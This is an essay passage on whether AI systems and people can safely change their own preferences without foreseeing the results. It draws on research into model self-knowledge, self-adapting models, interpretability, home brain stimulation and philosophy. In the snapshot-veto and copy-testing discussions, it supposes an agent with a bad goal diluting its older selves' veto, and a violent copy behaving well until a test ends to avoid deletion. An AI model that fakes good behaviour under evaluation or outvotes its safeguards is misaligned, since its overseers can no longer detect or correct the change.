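A model might recognise a change afterwards even if it could not foresee it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained on insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure," although none of its training examples described the code as insecure. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) cites a study in which misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful and changed their ratings after further training made them safer.

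These reports are patchy. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls this untrained self-knowledge unreliable and describes a way to train models to report what they have learned. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) explains that models can sometimes make such reports because fine-tuning leaves simple traces in their activations, but that they are less able to do so when a behaviour appears only after a particular trigger. It also mentions an experiment in which researchers added a concept's direction to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed anything. The model detected the concept about 20 percent of the time and never reported one when the researchers had added nothing.

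A further difficulty is that training a model to know itself better can change the model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which found that models' descriptions of themselves are mostly generic, describes training several models to predict how readily they would agree with whatever a question suggested. The models became much better at this, but the training also changed how readily they agreed, so a model could learn an accurate description of how it used to behave. The less a model's behaviour changed during training, the more accurate its predictions were.

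An agent that studied itself to choose its next preference might have the same problem if the study altered the preferences it was studying. It would then have to predict the effects of both the study and the edit.

### A model that writes its own lessons

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the program around a language model but left the model itself alone. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL that changes the model's own parameters. It works like this:

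1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it.
2. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on that list.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without being able to see it.
4. The system keeps the lists that led to the best answers and trains the model to write more like them.

Fine-tuning on the passages alone gave 33.5 percent correct answers, hardly better than no training. With lists that the model wrote, the figure was 39.7 percent before it had practised and 47.0 percent after two rounds of practice. The latter result was slightly better than with lists by GPT-4.1, a much more capable model.

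In a second experiment, a small model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles, for example by adding rotated copies of the examples. Its choices led to a correct answer 20 percent of the time before practice and 72.5 percent after. Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right training, and it solved all of them with a method designed by people.

SEAL learns which lessons work by trying them. The two rounds of practice with passages each used 50 passages and five lists per passage, for 500 trials in all. At 30 to 45 seconds each, the trials would take about four to six hours if run one after another. The model never examines its own parameters to decide what to write, and Zweiger and colleagues say that showing it all of them would be infeasible. Suber supposed that a machine with access to its code could at least read it. A language model's parameters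 are readable in principle, but there are far too many for the model to take in.

When Zweiger and colleagues had a model update itself on one passage after another, it gradually got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. Like the agent with the ten switches, the system could not detect this side effect, because it checked only the answers about the new passage.

SEAL changes knowledge and skills, not preferences, and people chose what counted as success. But it is an example of a system that can deliberately improve itself while knowing very little about how the improvement works or what it makes worse.

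### Reading the activity inside

If researchers could fully explain how a model works, they might be able to predict the effects of any edit, even one nobody had tried. For several years this was the main aim of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

In the early 2020s, researchers hoped to match each neuron, one of the simple units that make up a network, with a single concept. When that failed, they looked for combinations of neurons that matched concepts instead. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how these combinations also turned out to be less clear than they had seemed. A combination that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection to God, and different teams produced different maps of the same model.

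Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its more ambitious plans for reverse-engineering models and turned to problems with a more immediate use. Lindsey (2026) similarly writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of how models work, but now concentrates on research that could help with safety within 18 months. A full understanding has proved difficult to reach, but the team is having more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses these translations to monitor its models, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

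One of the team's reasons for the change is that developers need to anticipate how training will shape a model's character. They are already training and releasing models, so they can't wait for a complete theory. Suber predicted this order of events, and it holds at least for the people who build the machines.

Some researchers are more hopeful. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that neurons are much easier to understand than most of the field had believed. He made a preliminary estimate that about 90 percent of the neuron "poles" he studied in one model had one main job. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important finding but doesn't think it means that interpretability will soon be solved. Jonas and Kording knew which transistors their microchip needed for each video game, but they couldn't infer from this how the chip worked. A list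 of what each neuron does would be far more informative, but a developer would still have to work out what billions of parameters do together after an edit.

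## Whether an agent would wait until it knew, and whether a mistake would matter

Developers retrain language models without being able to predict everything the training will do, so the ability to change a mind doesn't guarantee knowledge of the results. The LessWrong commenter could still be right that, experiments aside, hardly anyone would accept a modification without high confidence in the outcome, and that anyone who did change by accident would be glad of it afterwards. If both claims are right, agents that can't predict the results will rarely change themselves, and they won't mind when they do.

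### People who stimulate their own brains

Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak electric current through the scalp into the brain. According to Wexler's *The Social Context of “Do-It-Yourself” Brain Stimulation* (2017), people began building devices and using them at home in late 2011, hoping to improve themselves. They did so even though nobody had fully explored the long-term effects on the brain, as Jwa points out in *Early adopters of the magical thinking cap* (2015).

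People who buy a device don't know much more. Scientific American reported that no consumer kit had gone through the testing that American regulators require of medical devices, so buyers had to rely on the manufacturer's claim that it worked. One company still distributed more than 20,000 tDCS products in 2016, twice as many as the year before. By October 2024, home devices were becoming popular for depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress (The Hospitalist, 2024).

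*Important insights on the growing home use of tDCS brain stimulation* (Fernandez, 2018) summarises Anna Wexler's survey of 339 people who had bought tDCS devices from seven companies. Nearly three quarters used tDCS to enhance their thinking, and about a third used it to treat their depression. Most kept to the currents and session lengths that scientists use, but 8.4 percent had given themselves 100 or more sessions, far more than in scientific studies. Ten people reported serious burns. Most people who used tDCS as a treatment thought it worked, while most of those who used it for other purposes thought it didn't.

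These people did not wait until they knew what the current would do, but they weren't reckless. *tDCS for Memory Enhancement* describes an earlier survey by Jwa, in which users knew the basic safety rules, worried about damaging their brains and looked up the risks in scientific papers. The home users in *Stakeholder perspectives on non-invasive brain stimulation* thought side effects were less likely than with medication. They seem to have been fairly confident that the device wouldn't do them much harm but much less sure what else it would do, which is less knowledge than the commenter expected people to demand.

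The commenter could answer that few people do this. Wexler wrote in 2017 that home stimulation was still a subculture, and that many of the users she had interviewed had since stopped. Neither survey was representative, and most buyers wanted better concentration, not new desires. Those treating depression come closest to changing their preferences, since depression often makes people lose interest in things they used to want. The surveys therefore show that some people will experiment on their brains without knowing the outcome, but not how many would rewrite their deepest preferences.

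Some people accept such uncertainty even when they fear a deep change. *Participant Experiences of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS)* describes a trial of tDCS for people who had gained weight on antipsychotic drugs. Nine participants felt uneasy but took part anyway. Their worries included brain damage, undiscovered side effects, and changes in their thinking or personality. Outside medicine, people emigrate, go to university and have children, knowing that this may change what they care about in ways they can't foresee.

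The commenter made an exception for experiments, which covers the trial and perhaps the home users. But the claim becomes less reassuring as this exception widens, because someone who experiments on their own preferences may end up with a new preference and not want to go back.

### When waiting costs too much

A rational agent may have good reasons not to wait. Suber suggests that we might let a machine risk crashing or brain damage to escape crippling pain. He leaves open whether it may take the same risk for a recreational high.

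Suppose a good change is worth 10 to an agent, a bad one costs it 100, and staying as it is is worth 0. If the change is irreversible and has a probability p of being good, its expected value is

10p − 100(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than 100/110, or about 91 percent. An agent with these values should be about as cautious as the commenter expects.

If the agent is in such pain that staying the same is worth −45, changing is better whenever p is above 50 percent, and if staying the same is worth −89, p only has to be above 10 percent. Waiting would make sense only if the agent could expect to learn more before it had suffered too much. Mr. B., who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years, had good reason to accept electrodes in his brain even though nobody could have listed all their effects.

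### Changes that can be undone

An agent that isn't suffering may not need to wait either, if it can try a change and reverse it. Suppose a trial lowers the agent's welfare by 1, a good change raises it by 10, and the agent undoes the change if it is bad. If p is the probability that the change is good, the trial is worth 10p − 1, so it is worthwhile whenever p is more than 10 percent. The agent can start with much less knowledge because it will learn the rest from the trial.

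This assumes that the agent always undoes a bad change. With even odds, such a trial is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If the changed agent keeps a bad change one time in five, the same trial is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.2 × (−100) − 1 = −6

The required odds rise quickly as the agent keeps more of its bad changes:

| Share of bad changes the agent keeps | Chance of a good change needed to justify the trial |
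|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 20% | 70% |
| All | 92% |

In the last row, the agent needs slightly better odds than for an irreversible change, because the trial makes it worse off and never leads it to undo the change.

An agent might be unable to reverse a bad change. Suber warns that a machine could leave itself paralysed, or too ignorant to understand the damage. An agent might also keep the change because it likes the result. The figure of −100 comes from the agent's original standards, but the narcissistic machine that became violent might rate its new condition at 10 and see nothing to undo.

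### Who judges the trial?

One participant in the LessWrong discussion of Suber's essay proposed that every self-modification should end automatically after a short time, and that something outside the agent should enforce the limit, so the changed agent couldn't extend the trial. The restored agent would then study its memories and recordings and decide by its original standards whether to make the change again.

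But a short trial will miss slow effects, such as the compulsions that Parkinson's drugs can cause. Suber adds that any harm the machine does to others during the trial may be permanent. He suggests that it experiment only when it can't hurt anyone, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before he listened to the sirens.

Another participant expected a machine to modify a copy of itself and destroy the copy if the original disliked the result, whatever the copy thought. The original's judgment would be intact even if the edit ruined the copy's. But someone else asked whether a machine would be clever enough to keep a copy of itself locked up. If the copy had become violent and knew the original would delete it for this, it would have a reason to behave well until the test was over.

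Suber calls the two versions Hal 1.0 and Hal 1.1 and points out that each may want to erase the other. Each would then be forcing "Hal" to be a version it would rather not be. He compares this to how people limit their future selves, for example by pouring away all the alcohol in the house. Hal 1.0's standards prevail in the test only because Hal 1.0 controls it.

The participant who proposed time limits also wanted to keep "snapshots" of earlier selves that could veto new changes, but saw how an agent could get around the veto. An agent that had acquired a bad goal could make many harmless-looking changes, each producing another snapshot with the same goal, until the older snapshots no longer had enough votes. Suppose a veto requires a quarter of the snapshots. Ten snapshots of the original agent can block any change at first, but after 31 such changes they are 10 out of 41, which is less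 than a quarter.

The agent could prevent this by giving its oldest snapshots a permanent veto, but then it might never improve on their standards. The same participant recalled caring mainly about food and physical comfort at first, and only later about friendship, play and study. An infant with a veto might have blocked those later interests. The participant also doubted it would be ethical to drag a twentieth-century human into the distant future as a safeguard.

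Suber suggests a "living will", in which the machine agrees in advance that others may restore it from a back-up if it botches the edit. The machine has to define "botched" clearly, so that the restoration carries out its own wishes. But it may not foresee every way the edit could go wrong. A machine that wanted to be less narcissistic might list blindness and memory loss without considering that the edit could make it violent. It could instead let an unedited copy decide, since the copy would recognise a disaster that nobody had listed.

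### The happy accident

If the safeguards fail, the commenter expects the changed agent to see the mistake as a happy accident. The agent had no chance to dread the change, and the commenter sees no reason for it to prioritize its old values afterwards.

The commenter concedes a good deal to Suber here, because an agent that changes its preferences by accident was able to change them without knowing the consequences. The commenter disputes only how much that ignorance matters.

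But the changed agent won't always be glad. The machine that botched its migraine surgery still hates its migraines, and the Parkinson's patients who were too embarrassed to mention their gambling don't seem glad of it either. An accident can change what an agent is driven to do without changing the standards by which it judges itself, which leaves it rather like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. The agent can count on being glad only if the accident changes those standards too.

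### Pills for Gandhi and Arneson

erratio, a contributor to LessWrong, imagines a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to Gandhi but leave all his other values alone. Gandhi would refuse it, because he doesn't want his future self to do things that his present self abhors. If later approval made up for everything, he would have no reason to refuse, and his friends would have no reason to stop somebody slipping the pill into his tea.

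erratio asks what Gandhi should do if he were the only person who could kill a researcher about to complete a dangerous AI. He might take the pill if he wants as few people as possible to die, but he would still be deciding by his present values.

A defender of the happy accident could say that Gandhi's pill is bad only because of the people he would kill. The philosopher Richard Arneson (2006), in *Desire Formation and Human Good*, describes a pill to which this reply doesn't apply. He imagines that he is married to Sam, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would remove all these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. It would also make his life more satisfying overall. (To leave Sam's feelings out of it, suppose that Sam takes a similar pill.)

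Many people would refuse such a pill, even if they were certain they would be glad afterwards that they had taken it. John Rawls objected to theories on which people should accept offers like this. He thought these theories reduced us to "bare persons", who would abandon any attachment or loyalty for the sake of greater satisfaction.

However, ignoring what one will want later can be a mistake. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, accepts that a person's future reasons sometimes have authority over what they should do now. For example, a student who doesn't care about her pension should probably save for one anyway. But she will want money at seventy whatever she does today, whereas Arneson will want sermons and television only if he takes the pill. If he refuses it, he will never have those desires, so he isn't neglecting them.

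One can therefore hold that it is good to satisfy the preferences people have, or will have anyway, but that creating new preferences and satisfying them doesn't make up for abandoning the old ones. This view explains why Arneson may refuse the pill, but it also awkwardly implies that parents have little reason, for the child's own sake, to encourage a love of music, since a child who never learns to love music won't miss it.

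The view also gives less guidance on what to do after an accident. Once Arneson has swallowed the pill by mistake, his new desires exist and count for something, so the reasons for refusing the pill aren't automatically reasons for reversing its effects.

### The claims of later selves

In another LessWrong discussion, one participant defended the later self more directly, arguing that the person who will live in the future has a better claim to decide what it should be like than the person planning it now. The participant reasoned that our future selves needn't defer to us because we don't defer to our own past selves.

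The participant accepted that this left no good objection to being changed overnight into someone who wanted to kill puppies. Others asked about a pill that would make people look forward to suicide and then kill themselves happily. The participant would refuse it because death would prevent any further happiness, but couldn't justify refusing a pill that also removed this concern for happiness. On this view, an agent has no good objection to any change deep enough to make the agent approve of it.

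Ordinary life supports deferring to later selves less than this argument needs. A woman of forty isn't bound by what she wanted at ten, but that is partly because she has learned a lot since then. An agent whose preferences change through an error in its code may have learned nothing. Suber's machine that searched for joy and came to prefer tranquillity has a stronger claim to have its new preference respected than a machine that deleted the wrong line of code.

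### "I'll be glad I did it"

In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) examines the step from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it". This reasoning often works. For example, one evening she was deciding whether to write a paper or see a film. She realised she would be glad the next day if she had worked on the paper, and this helped her see that she should.

The step fails if a drug would lead her to make terrible choices and be glad she made them. The commenter could reply that this gladness would be unreasonable, but Harman also gives cases in which the later gladness is reasonable. A fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby can predict that she will love the child and be glad it exists. Harman thinks she should still wait, because her life will go much better if she has children later.

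Harman's explanation is that reasonable preferences depend partly on whom we love. Once the child exists, the mother's love makes it reasonable for her to prefer having had the child. Before she conceives, there is no child for her to love, so the same preference would be unreasonable. Harman therefore rejects a principle she calls "Reflection for Desires". According to this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when you will be no worse informed and no worse at judging, you should have it now.

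A similar principle may be true of beliefs. If I know that I will have better evidence tomorrow and will then believe it is going to rain, I should probably believe it today. Beliefs are always supposed to be true, whereas what it is reasonable to want can change as the person changes.

The girl would also be glad if she waited, because she would love the child she had later. The same reasoning would therefore support both having a baby now and waiting. She can't settle the matter by asking which choice would make her gladder. Harman describes, for example, Mary, who has four children and can barely make ends meet. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would be more intensely glad to have the child than she would ever be that she had been prudent.

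If Harman is right, the commenter is partly right. An agent changed by accident may reasonably be glad of it and needn't want its old self back. But its gladness doesn't show that the accident was harmless, or that the original agent should have worried less about it.

Harman thinks that gladness is good evidence that a choice was good when the same fact makes the choice good and makes the person glad of it. Suppose an edit is equally likely to be good or bad, and machines are glad after 90 percent of good edits and 30 percent of bad ones. If a machine is glad, the chance that its edit was good is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75 percent. If every edit leaves the machine glad because it also changes the machine's standards, the chance stays at 50 percent, so a machine that tries an edit and judges it by the changed standards learns nothing from its approval.

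### The clown's broken legs

In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) considers people who make such choices for somebody else. One of the last of the Fratellini family of clowns told a television audience in Paris that when he was a child his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically. Howard thinks the father would not have been justified even if he had correctly predicted his son's gratitude.

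Howard and Harman disagree about whether it is worse to be deaf than to hear, and so about whether parents should give a deaf baby a cochlear implant. But both hold that parents can't justify their choice just by predicting that they will be glad of it. Howard proposes considering the child's likely attitudes in all the relevant futures, including those in which the parents choose differently. For example, a Fratellini whose legs had not been broken would presumably have been glad of that and horrified by the alternative.

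An agent that edits its own preferences resembles a parent in some ways, since its choice helps determine the values by which that choice will later be judged. The violent machine may approve of its edit, but without the edit it would have been glad to remain peaceful. Both attitudes would count under Howard's test, but the commenter considers only the first.

### Consent before and approval after

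Suber gives no weight to later approval, which he calls retroactive consent. If he could make you vile and make you like it, he writes, it would be "a horrible imposition", even though you would approve afterwards. A machine that chooses each step in a chain of changes differs because it consents to every step beforehand. But Suber allows that its consent may be invalid if it has its present desire only because of earlier amateur surgery.

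A machine that consents to an edit and accidentally becomes violent has not consented to becoming violent. Whether it accepted the risk depends on what it knew. It did if it knew that two out of 100 similar machines had become violent, but not if the possibility never occurred to it.

Suber discusses John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. Most people Suber has asked would stop the man, warn him, and let him cross if he still wanted to. By the same reasoning, a machine that doesn't know what an edit will do loses the chance to refuse it, even if it is pleased afterwards.

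But Suber also defends later selves. He says many sane and worthy adults have become something their younger selves would have deplored, and are happy. If a machine is still competent and its new desires harm nobody else, restoring it from a back-up without its earlier consent would override its judgment. He compares this to "deprogramming" a Methodist who has become a Muslim. He doesn't rule it out, but the burden of justification would fall on those who wanted to change the machine back, even if it had once desperately wanted to avoid becoming what it is.
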